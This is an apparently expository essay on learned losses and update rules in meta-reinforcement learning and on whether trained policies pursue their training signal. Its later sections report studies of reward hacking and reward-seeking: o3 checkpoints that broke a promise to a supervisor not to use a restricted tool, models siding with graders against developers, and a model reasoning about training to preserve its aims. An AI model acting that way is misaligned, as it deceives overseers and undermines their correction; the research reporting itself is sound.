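Let a rule move the parameters in the direction $g(\theta)$, which has one component for each parameter. If the rule is gradient descent on a smooth loss $L$, then $g = -\nabla L$, and differentiating once more gives

$$\frac{\partial g_i}{\partial \theta_j} = -\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_j\,\partial \theta_i} = \frac{\partial g_j}{\partial \theta_i}$$

because the order of differentiation makes no difference. The effect of parameter $j$ on the update of parameter $i$ must equal the effect of $i$ on the update of $j$, so the matrix of partial derivatives is symmetric. The converse also holds if $g$ is smooth on the whole parameter space. When the matrix is symmetric everywhere, a loss exists, and adding up $-g$ along any path recovers it.

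Gradient descent on $\tfrac12(x-y)^2$ moves $x$ in the direction $y-x$ and $y$ in the direction $x-y$. Each parameter affects the other's update with the same coefficient, 1, so the rule passes. A rule that moves $x$ by $y$ and $y$ by $-x$ fails, because the coefficients are 1 and −1. It moves the parameters in circles around the origin, and no loss can keep falling along a path that returns to its starting point.

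On a fixed batch of data, an update rule derived from a smooth learned loss always has an objective, because its updates are gradients of that loss. This is not guaranteed when a policy collects its own data. The data then depend on $\theta$, but the inner gradient doesn't account for that dependence, so the average update may not be the gradient of any function.

### Temporal-difference learning

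Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a standard hand-written method for estimating a state's value, meaning the total future reward with later rewards discounted. After each move, TD shifts the estimate for the state the agent just left toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

Take three states that an agent visits in a cycle, 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, with a discount of 0.9. Each state makes up a third of the agent's experience, so the average updates are

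$$g_1 = \tfrac13(r_1 + 0.9V_2 - V_1), \quad g_2 = \tfrac13(r_2 + 0.9V_3 - V_2), \quad g_3 = \tfrac13(r_3 + 0.9V_1 - V_3)$$

and the matrix of partial derivatives is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.33 & 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.33 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0 & -0.33 \end{pmatrix}$$

The update of state 1 depends on the value of state 2 with coefficient 0.3, but the update of state 2 does not depend on the value of state 1, so no fixed loss has these updates as its gradient. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) gives the same argument for TD with linear estimates in general.

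With the rewards and $V_3$ fixed at zero, we can raise $V_1$ and $V_2$ from 0 to 1 in either order. Integrating $-g$ along the path gives a total rise of 1/3 if $V_1$ goes first and 1/30 if $V_2$ goes first. A loss with gradient $-g$ would therefore need two different values at the same point, so it can't exist.

With small steps, TD still brings the three estimates to the true values from any starting point, along a spiral. Liu and Olshevsky (2020), in *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, explain why using a quadratic function that combines the errors in the estimates with the differences between the errors of successive states. On average, a TD update moves the estimates exactly as far toward the solution as half the gradient of this quadratic would, and the two differ only in their motion perpendicular to that direction. The result covers estimates that are linear in the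 parameters, and TD can diverge with nonlinear ones.

Many policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, have a related flaw because they omit a discount factor that appears in the theorem they are based on. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) proved that the resulting average update need not be the gradient of any function, and that on some tasks it drives the agent toward the worst possible policy.

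A rule without a loss can therefore learn well or badly, sometimes depending only on where it starts. Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, studied networks in which some connections move in the opposite direction from gradient descent. Their smallest network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and should learn to multiply by $s$:

$$\dot w_1 = w_2(s - w_1w_2), \qquad \dot w_2 = -w_1(s - w_1w_2)$$

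Gradient descent would have a plus sign in the second equation. With the minus sign, $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ never changes, so the weights move along a circle. If $s = 1$ and the weights start at (0.2, 2), they settle near (0.51, 1.94), where their product is 1. If they start at (0.5, 0.5), their product can never exceed 0.25, and they go around the circle forever. In some larger networks, a moderate number of reversed connections did no harm and sometimes made learning faster than gradient descent.

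### A learned rule with no loss inside

Unsupervised learning trains a network on unlabeled data, hoping its internal features will be useful for later tasks. Researchers have not agreed on a quantity to minimize, so they usually pick a stand-in, such as the network's error in reconstructing its input. In *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018) learned the update rule instead.

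In Metz and colleagues' system, every neuron of the trained network has a small update network attached to it, and all the update networks share the same meta-parameters. An update network takes in its neuron's activity and a signal from the layer above and produces a new signal. Each weight then changes according to the signals at its two ends. This resembles backpropagation, but backpropagation starts from the error on a loss, and they write that in their system "there is no loss".

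Meta-training still has an objective, $J$. The outer loop fits a linear regression from the network's features to the labels of a few examples, then measures how well the regression predicts the labels of other examples. $J$ is the sum of these measurements over the whole inner run. The labels affect the rule only through $J$. The finished rule trains new networks without labels, and nothing in it scores one set of weights against another. Although meta-training used only images, the rule also worked on a text task, on inputs in scrambled order, and on networks of different widths and depths.

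### From LPG to DiscoRL

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which applies the same approach to reinforcement learning. In each state, an LPG agent outputs its action probabilities $\pi$ and a prediction vector $y$ of 30 numbers, and nobody decides in advance what those numbers should predict.

The rule is a recurrent network that processes a stretch of the agent's experience from back to front. At each step it takes in the reward, whether the episode ended, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the predictions for the current and next states. It returns a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$, and the agent's parameters then move in the direction

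$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) \;-\; \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\big]$$

A positive $\hat\pi$ makes the chosen action more likely. The second term moves the agent's predictions toward the target, where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the distance between them and $\alpha_y$ sets how strongly they are pulled together. The target can affect behavior only indirectly, if the rule comes to use the predictions when it computes $\hat\pi$, much as hand-written rules use value estimates.

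The meta-objective was the agent's return at the end of its lifetime, averaged over many environments, but the outer loop differentiated through only a limited number of updates at a time and added terms to stabilize training. Meta-training used three kinds of toy world with five variations each. LPG beat A2C, a hand-written algorithm, on most of these worlds. A version restricted to ordinary value estimates did much worse, so it was important that LPG could learn what to predict. On Atari games, which are far more complex than anything in its meta-training, LPG trained agents that outperformed humans on 14 games but was still behind A2C overall.

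DiscoRL, published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), scaled up this approach. Hundreds of agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment, and all share one "meta-network" that produces the targets for their policies and predictions. The meta-objective is again the reward that the agents earn after their updates, and a meta-gradient through those updates improves the meta-network. DiscoRL has two main versions.

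| Rule | Environments used for meta-training | Unseen environments used for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen (games with random levels), DMLab-30 (3D tasks), Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57 achieved an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. This is the average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The agents were new, but the rule had been discovered on the same games, so the unseen environments are a stronger test. DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods there. The rule's predictions had also acquired meanings of their own, predicting upcoming large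 rewards and how random the policy was about to become.

Later tests in smaller settings gave more mixed results. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) used the DiscoRL procedure to discover a new rule from sixteen randomly generated environments, with less than one percent of the experience used to discover Disco57. Gaspard then trained small agents with each of four methods: the new rule, its untrained starting version, Disco103, and DQN, a hand-written method that uses TD-style targets. The table gives the average final return of five agents per game after 4 million steps.

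| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 led on two tasks and DQN on four, although results for the same rule often varied widely between agents. These agents received the Atari console's memory as input instead of the screen and had far less training than the agents in the *Nature* experiments, so the table provides little evidence about Disco103 at full scale. It does show that meta-training made the new rule more useful on tasks outside its meta-training.

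### A new loss at every step

The DiscoRL paper describes its meta-network as defining a loss function, which is accurate for a single update. The rule produces targets, which are held constant while the agent takes a gradient step toward them. At the next step, the rule computes new targets from new experience and from the predictions the agent has just changed.

TD has the same structure. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) writes each update as a step on a squared error whose target stays fixed for that step, and *TD Convergence* (2023) treats the whole run as a sequence of optimization problems, each depending on the previous solution. Suppose that in the three-state cycle, leaving state 1 gives a reward of 1 and the other moves give 0. The true values are then about 3.69, 2.99 and 3.32. If the estimates start at zero, the first targets are 1, 0 and 0. The first step's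 loss is 27 times higher at the true values than at the starting estimates, so TD reaches the true values only because the loss keeps changing.

A loss for a single step is also easy to find, because for any update $g_k$, the linear function $-g_k \cdot \theta$ has $g_k$ as its downhill direction. We therefore can't infer what the run as a whole is minimizing from the fact that each step has a loss.

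Memory makes a single loss harder still to find. DiscoRL's meta-network carries an internal state from one update to the next, so the full rule has the form

$$(\theta_{k+1}, m_{k+1}) = U_\phi(\theta_k, m_k, D_k)$$

where $m$ is the memory and $D$ the agent's experience. The same parameters and experience can produce different updates on different occasions, so there is no single field $g(\theta)$ to test. Momentum has a memory too, but it stores only gradients, and in ordinary training these all come from one fixed loss.

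Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, measured how much this memory matters for Disco103. In Catch, a simple game, agents learned well when all rewards were multiplied by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, agents learned well only with multipliers of 1 or more. Luo also gave new agents the memory of an earlier one and held it fixed, keeping the rule's weights the same throughout. With rewards at a thousandth of their normal size, new agents scored 0.93 out of 1 with a memory from an agent trained at that same scale, but 0.02 with one from an agent trained at a thousand times the normal size.

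In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues), the outer loop revises the objective while the agent is learning. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), language models write update rules as programs. Each program contains a loss, but the loss can depend on internal state that the program updates, so even readable code does not guarantee a fixed objective.

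### What is left to compare

The maze system with the red doors had three objectives to compare: $J$, the learned loss and the policy objective $G$. If a learned update rule replaces the learned loss, the system may have no objective between $J$ and $G$. In that case, an inspector can't find a weight of 0.8 showing that the inner loop favors red lamps. The inspector can still give the rule a route that ends at a lamp and see whether the route becomes more likely, but the result may depend on the agent's current predictions, the other routes in the batch and the rule's memory.

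This leaves a gap in both ways of applying the 2019 terms. If the inner loop is the base optimizer, it has no base objective. If the outer loop is the base optimizer, $J$ is the base objective, but the inner learner has no mesa-objective because it has no explicit objective to select by. The outer loop still needs $J$ as its score. $G$ may also remain, because a policy can plan toward a goal whether or not its training descended a fixed loss. The only comparison left is between $J$ and $G$.

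Having an update rule without an explicit loss is less of a practical disadvantage than it might seem when the alternative is a loss network that nobody can interpret. But even an uninterpretable loss gives a number for any policy on a fixed set of data, so one can use it to compare two policies without training either, which isn't possible with a rule that only produces updates.

### Assigning an objective from outside

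One reply is that the symmetry test is too strict. Suppose two parameters interact in a loss, and an engineer gives the first a learning rate of 0.1 and the second a learning rate of 0.2. A small change in the first parameter then affects the second's update twice as much as an equal change in the second affects the first's update. The rule therefore fails the test, even though most people would say it descends the loss.

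Natural gradient descent allows for such cases. It multiplies the gradient by a matrix:

$$g = -M^{-1}(\theta)\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

$M$ must be symmetric and positive definite, which ensures that small steps still go downhill. It acts as a metric, or measure of distance, on parameter space. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024) proved in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* that a wide class of rules that improve a score can be written this way, with that score as $L$. The class includes every score-improving rule that changes the parameters continuously. The score can also get worse for a while if it improves over a longer window, in which case its average over the window serves as $L$.

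The three-state cycle qualifies, with the squared distance from the true values as $L$. If only the estimate for state 1 is wrong, TD moves it toward the right value but also pushes the estimate for state 3, which relies on it, away from its own. The update points 42 degrees away from the direct route to the true values, but a small enough step still reduces $L$. The metric $M$ has to change from point to point, because TD spirals here and descent on a quadratic loss with a constant metric never does.

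That freedom makes the result a weak way to find an objective. The proof takes a score that is already improving and builds the metric around it. Liu and Olshevsky's quadratic also falls throughout the three-state run, so it would serve just as well as the squared distance, although the two rank wrong estimates differently. For DiscoRL, the obvious candidate is the agent's return. The rule counts as natural gradient descent on return on tasks where it raises return, but not where it lowers it. Since this classification depends on whether the rule has already succeeded, it can't be used to predict whether the rule will succeed on a new task.

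A behavioral objective, the one a system appears to pursue, has similar limits. Watching many training runs may give a good summary of what a rule improves under similar conditions, but it can also lead observers to credit the rule with too much. In one of Luo's tests, the effects of the agent's actions in Catch suddenly reversed, and Disco103 appeared to recover much better than DQN. When Luo gave both methods equally large stores of past experience, DQN came out slightly ahead.

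In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) used Disco103 to train an agent alongside a partner that was also learning. In short navigation runs, the pair's return rose by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before any training. The pair's return alone might also have misled an observer into concluding that the rule was improving the agent's own navigation.

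### Finding where training comes to rest

Another reply is to look for a rule's fixed points, the parameters at which it stops making changes, which requires no loss. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) analyzes TD using the matrix of partial derivatives of its update in place of a loss's second derivatives. If this matrix is negative definite, meaning that it never pushes a deviation further in its own direction, small enough steps always bring the parameters closer to the fixed point. The matrix for the three-state cycle meets this condition.

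For a rule found by machine, the evidence has to come from experiments. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that LPG could in principle "cycle or diverge", since the outer loop selected it only for the performance of its agents. They tested this by holding a policy fixed and letting LPG update two sets of predictions from different random starting points. Both sets converged to almost the same numbers. A small network could also recover the states' true values from the predictions, at several discount factors besides the one LPG was using. So the predictions had a stable meaning, at least for fixed policies in small grid worlds.

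Even without an objective, an update rule's fixed points identify where training would settle, which is often the most useful thing to know about an objective. They do not rank the parameters along the way, and a run may end long before it reaches a fixed point, as the three-step runs on the one-parameter loss did. With DiscoRL, a fixed point would also have to include the rule's memory and the experience that the agent's own policy generates.

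### Restricting what the outer loop can learn

The most secure reply is to choose a family of rules that all share a known optimum, and let the outer loop search only within it. Mirror learning, a theoretical framework that covers PPO, defines such a family. As Goldie and colleagues explain, it updates a policy by

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[A_{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{D}_{\pi_k}(\pi\,|\,s)\big]$$

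The advantage $A$ is how much better an action is than the current policy's average. The drift $\mathcal{D}$ is a penalty for moving away from the current policy. It must never be negative, and both its value and its gradient must be zero at the current policy.

These conditions keep the drift term from changing which policy is optimal. Leaving the policy unchanged scores zero, so the policy that maximizes the objective must gain at least as much in advantage as it loses to drift, and therefore can't be worse than the old one. Because the drift is flat at the current policy, it can't cancel out a small improvement, so training stops only when no improvement is available.

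An example with two actions shows what each condition contributes. Suppose the good action has a reward of 1 and the bad one a reward of 0. Let $p$ and $q$ be the current and next probabilities of the good action. The expected advantage is then $q - p$.

| Drift | Condition broken | Next policy | Where training ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5(q-p)^2$ | None | $p + 0.1$, up to 1 | 1, the optimum |
| $5(q-0.5)^2$ | Zero at the current policy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
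| $1.5\,\lvert q-p\rvert$ | Flat at the current policy | $p$ | Wherever it started |
| $-5(q-p)^2$ | Never negative | 0 or 1 | Nowhere: it alternates between 0 and 1 |

In the top row, replacing 5 with any other positive number changes only the speed. An outer loop could even choose a different number at every step without moving the optimum.

*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), by Lu and colleagues, put this into practice. Its outer loop evolved a neural network for the drift, the Learned Policy Optimisation described earlier. When the new policy gives an action the same probability as the old one, all the network's inputs are zero, and because the network has no constant terms, its output is zero too. A final operation removes negative values. Lu and colleagues also studied the evolved network and wrote a readable formula by hand that behaves similarly.

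Mirror learning restores more of an objective than the other replies do. The function being maximized still changes at every step, but every step should improve expected return, an objective known before anyone runs the rule. However, it narrows the search. The outer loop can't learn what to predict, as it can in LPG and DiscoRL, and it can't move the optimum even when that would help a limited agent, as the bonus for neglected actions helped the foraging bird.

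The guarantee also assumes exact advantages and a complete maximization at each step, but real training uses estimates and a few gradient steps on a neural network. It covers only the reward in the training environments, so in the maze system no choice of drift could distinguish a policy that seeks doors from one that seeks red things.

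## Does a policy trained under a learned loss pursue that loss?

A policy trained under a learned loss need not pursue that loss, in the sense of acting in order to keep it low. The loss determines how the policy's parameters change during training, and in most of these systems the policy never receives the loss's value. In the maze system with the red doors, the planner walked to the bare end of a corridor, where the learned loss assigned a value of zero. That agent was invented, but real agents have also learned to pursue things that their training signal did not reward. However, there is evidence from 2026 that some language models have begun to pursue the training signal itself.

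### Four senses of "loss"

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes four ways people talk about a loss function. They may mean the physical computation that changes the network during training, or the mathematical function which that computation implements. They may also speak of a loss as representing a goal, as in "a loss that is aligned with writing good novels", or of an agent that wants its loss to be low. Turner would keep the first two senses and drop the third, and would rather describe what kind of thinking the trained system should have and how the loss would produce it.

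Turner would allow the fourth sense only if it were more specific, because "wanting low loss" is ambiguous. An agent could want a low number in the computer memory that stores the loss, or it could want outcomes that the function would score well. In the maze system, the first kind of agent would overwrite the number if it had access to the computer, while the second would walk to a red lamp.

Learned losses support Turner's case against the third sense. The outer loop selected the one-parameter loss because three steps on it bring a policy to 1, even though its minimum is at 2.05. Anyone who read that loss as a statement of aims would wrongly conclude that the aim is to reach 2.05.

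### Reward as an update and reward as a goal

Turner makes a related argument about reward in policy gradient methods such as PPO. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these updates. But by then, training has strengthened routines about trash and none about buttons, so the robot has no particular reason to press the button itself. Turner concludes that trained agents generally don't optimize for reward.

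Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. In a 2026 talk on natural agency, de Font Reaulx describes the same tension as two demands on reward, which has to provide update signals and also be something the agent tries to achieve.

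The strongest replies to Turner's argument concern the kinds of system it covers. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest cases are agents that plan by predicted reward, as the foraging bird did with its internal reward, but Turner's argument excludes them. However, a policy gradient method can also produce a network that itself learns from reward, as the bandit agents trained with RL² do.

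Turner's original argument relied partly on the premise that training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent already has them, which a robot early in training does not. A language model, however, has read about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted this and considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

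### What the policy can observe

In a method like ML3, only the inner loop uses the value of the learned loss, and the policy never receives it. The policy can still come to rank outcomes much as the loss does, because training strengthens whatever behavior the loss favors.

If a policy receives a learned reward signal as an input, it could use the signal as evidence about its task, for example by returning to a door that was rewarded before. It could also come to pursue a high signal as its goal. The two look the same as long as the signal is accurate, so a tester would have to falsify it, perhaps by setting it to 1 whenever the agent stands on a certain tile. An agent that pursues doors and recognizes them by sight should ignore the tile, while one that pursues a high signal should stand on it. The test wouldn't work on a bandit agent, whose only evidence of success is the signal.

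Language models fall between these cases. They usually don't see their reward as a number, but they can have beliefs about what earns it.

### Telling the outcomes apart

Training could leave a policy pursuing $J$, the learned loss, a proxy that fitted the training tasks, or nothing worth calling an objective. In the maze system, the learned loss gave doors a weight of 0.2 and red things a weight of 0.8. Each case would produce a different result in a new maze with a blue door, a red lamp and a bare corridor end.

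| What the policy pursues | Choice in the new maze | What further tests should show |
|---|---|---|
| $J$ | Blue door | It seeks doors of any color, wherever they are |
| The learned loss | Red lamp | Without the lamp, it prefers the blue door to the bare end |
| A proxy, such as corridor ends | Bare end | It ignores doors and lamps elsewhere |
| Nothing describable as an objective | No stable choice | Irrelevant details, such as the starting square, change its choices |

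A single choice is weak evidence that a policy pursues the learned loss. A policy that walks to the lamp may have learned to pursue that loss, or it may favor red for some other reason. In the original maze system, the weight of 0.8 could not have caused this choice, because the weights (0.2, 0.8) and (1, 0) gave every training route the same loss and therefore had the same gradients. Both would have produced the same policy from the same starting parameters and random draws.

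In general, if two losses are the same function of the policy's parameters on the training tasks, the trained policy can't contain any information about which of them trained it.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example of a policy competently pursuing the wrong thing comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to play CoinRun. In this simple video game, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still ran capably to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

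A success rate alone can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent carried on to the right after passing the coin, and its higher rate may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels made Langosco and colleagues' agents go for it much more often in the test. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for an agent to seek coins anywhere. The reward was for the coin in every case, so the reward function alone did not determine what the agents pursued.

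The experiment also bears more directly on learned losses, because part of its training signal was learned. PPO trains a policy with a critic, a second network that learns to estimate future reward and influences which actions training reinforces. However, no outer loop selects the critic for the policies it produces. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and its highest values to states where the agent was touching the end wall. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. A policy that shared the critic's ranking would have stayed at the wall, but in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent ran straight through, because the policy had learned to move right.

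An agent can learn to pursue a proxy that matches the reward only imperfectly during training. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and opening each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that gathered keys did well. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to collect keys partly because keys provide more frequent feedback than the reward does. Learned rewards are often meant to provide such feedback, as the thirst penalty did for the Q-learner, so a policy might adopt that guidance as a goal.

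None of this shows that the agents were mesa-optimizers, and Langosco and colleagues do not claim that it does.

### Do language models seek reward?

The CoinRun agent had no information about how its training worked, but a language model may have a lot. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and its beliefs about the grader guide its behavior. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves just like a model that follows the developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what they intended.

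They therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as company style guides and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain feature $f$ and another party, such as the developer, prefers the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

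where $R$ is the share of outputs with feature $f$, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Including a second party matters, because a model that learned only about the grader's preference might infer that users shared it.

The documents described what each party prefers. They left out how AI models behave because a model might imitate a description of itself. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, gives some evidence for this concern. It found that documents that only discussed Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its reward could make a model trained on them exploit such flaws more or less often.

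Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
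|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference, so the late checkpoint usually sided with the grader against its developer. The tendency also rose, on average, across 14 coding evaluations where the options were neutral style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the company's leadership, the gaps changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that the models had simply become more responsive to authority in general.

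In a check on other models, a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to exploit flaws in its reward had, as expected, a larger average gap than the unmodified model (86 points compared with 33). In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, Højmark and colleagues add that a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5 moved far less.

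This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader rewards. However, the evidence comes from particular tasks and unfinished models, and the models did not always recall the planted beliefs when they were relevant. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* notes that there may be better ways to instill beliefs, and suggests inserting the belief into the model's written reasoning as an alternative that takes fewer resources. This would not work well for reasoning the model doesn't write down.

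The results are some evidence against Turner's argument. In one hand-picked transcript, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number but returned 4, because a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint chose reward over the task. But Turner's prediction is about systems that meet a stronger condition. They reliably make such choices and also interfere with the reward signal itself, for example by editing the reward function.

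It is also unclear what the o3 checkpoints wanted, if anything. Højmark and colleagues' definition does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another aim. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* argues that o3 late in this training was not just seeking reward on the current episode, and concludes "we can't tell what it is". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes some close alternatives, including a model that wants training to reinforce each of its actions and one that wants to be deployed regardless of reward.

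A model can even reason about reward as Turner does, as an update to the model. *Misaligned!* quotes a report by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, on Z.ai's model GLM-5.3. In one or two of every thousand test runs, the model reasoned without prompting about how its actions might become training data. For instance, it considered that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make similar actions more likely later. A model that reasons this way could turn down reward to preserve its present aims.

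Low rates of cheating don't settle the question either. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that on a new benchmark from the startup Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in its reward at a rate of 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. But a model may cheat out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult software tests, without reasoning about reward. And a reward-seeker that expects graders to penalize cheating has a reason not to cheat.

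All these studies concern graders that people can describe in words. A language model might learn about a loss that another language model wrote as code, if the code appeared in its training data. It is harder to see how a small robot controller could form any belief about the network that computes its loss.

### Cooperation that the inner loss did not reward

A policy can also do what its own loss discourages if an outer loop selects for that behavior. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its past self. At each step the agent cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and its previous one.

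| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The inner loop was a policy gradient method with a discount factor of zero, which optimizes only the current reward and so should train the agent to defect.

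Krueger and colleagues wanted the learner to defect. They were concerned about systems such as news recommenders, which can become more accurate either by predicting users better or by making users easier to predict. A learner that ignores the future has no incentive to change its users now so that it can predict them more accurately later.

They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners at once. After a set number of steps, it ranks the learners by their reward on the last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts the learning rates. The copies include the policy's parameters.

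The learners often came to favor cooperation with the outer loop, provided that the population was large and the intervals between rounds of copying were short, but almost never did without it. The reward table and the inner loss were the same in both cases. In a prediction task, learners under the outer loop were also more likely to make a deliberately bad prediction, which added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error but made one of the next targets perfectly predictable.

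One explanation is that the outer loop optimizes reward over a longer horizon. In a control experiment, Krueger and colleagues used a different outer loop that maximized total reward over the interval, and cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. But population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, when it compared learners on the same present reward that the inner loop used. The likely reason is that learners that cooperate now probably cooperated at the last step too, so they are collecting the benefit when the outer loop compares rewards.

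The same paper uses a population of five learners to show how copying can favor cooperation. All five cooperate and earn 0, and then one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over a second learner. At the next step, the second learner earns 1/2 and the first earns −1/2, so the outer loop replaces the first with a copy of the second, which changes nothing because both defect. One step later, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0. The outer loop now copies cooperators, and defection dies out.

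This correlation can have an effect even without an outer loop. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a specially chosen starting point. Krueger and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They rotated the learners through copies of the game so that any cooperation benefited the next learner. This lowered cooperation nearly to the level without an outer loop, although groups of ten with one-step intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop increased accuracy but also changed the users faster, and rotation did not prevent this.

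The experiment gives a good reason to avoid calling the inner loss "the" base objective when there is a second loop. Two processes selected among these policies, and someone who knew only the inner loss would have predicted the wrong behavior. Knowing $J$ as well would not always have helped, because with one-step intervals both loops used the present reward. One also needs to know what the outer loop compares and copies.

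The result applies less directly when a frozen learned loss trains a fresh policy. Population-based training copies policies, but an outer loop that has adjusted only $\phi$ can affect the new policy only through the loss. Such an outer loop could produce cooperation only by learning a loss that favors it, and the inner loss would then correctly predict the policy's behavior.

These policies also had nothing that could count as an objective of their own. Each was a single number that set the probability of defecting, so cooperation was a fixed tendency rather than a plan to earn more later. A larger network might be able to form such a plan. *Open Problems with Myopia* points out that short-sighted training is not enough to ensure short-sighted thinking, and *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* proposes giving the same game to language models.

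### A direct test

A more direct experiment would hold $J$ fixed, train policies under different learned losses until they do equally well on $J$, and compare their actions on tasks where the losses rank actions differently. Each experiment above did part of this. Langosco and colleagues varied the training levels but kept the same reward, and Krueger and colleagues varied the outer loop but kept the same inner loss.

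The losses with weights (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8) are identical on the red-door mazes, so the mazes would need to change first. Adding red lamps and plain dead ends to the training mazes would make the two losses differ.

| Where the route ends | $J$ | Loss A: weights (1, 0), sign reversed | Loss B: weights (0.2, 0.8), sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door (training and test) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red lamp (training and test) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
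| Dead end (training and test) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue door (test only) | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

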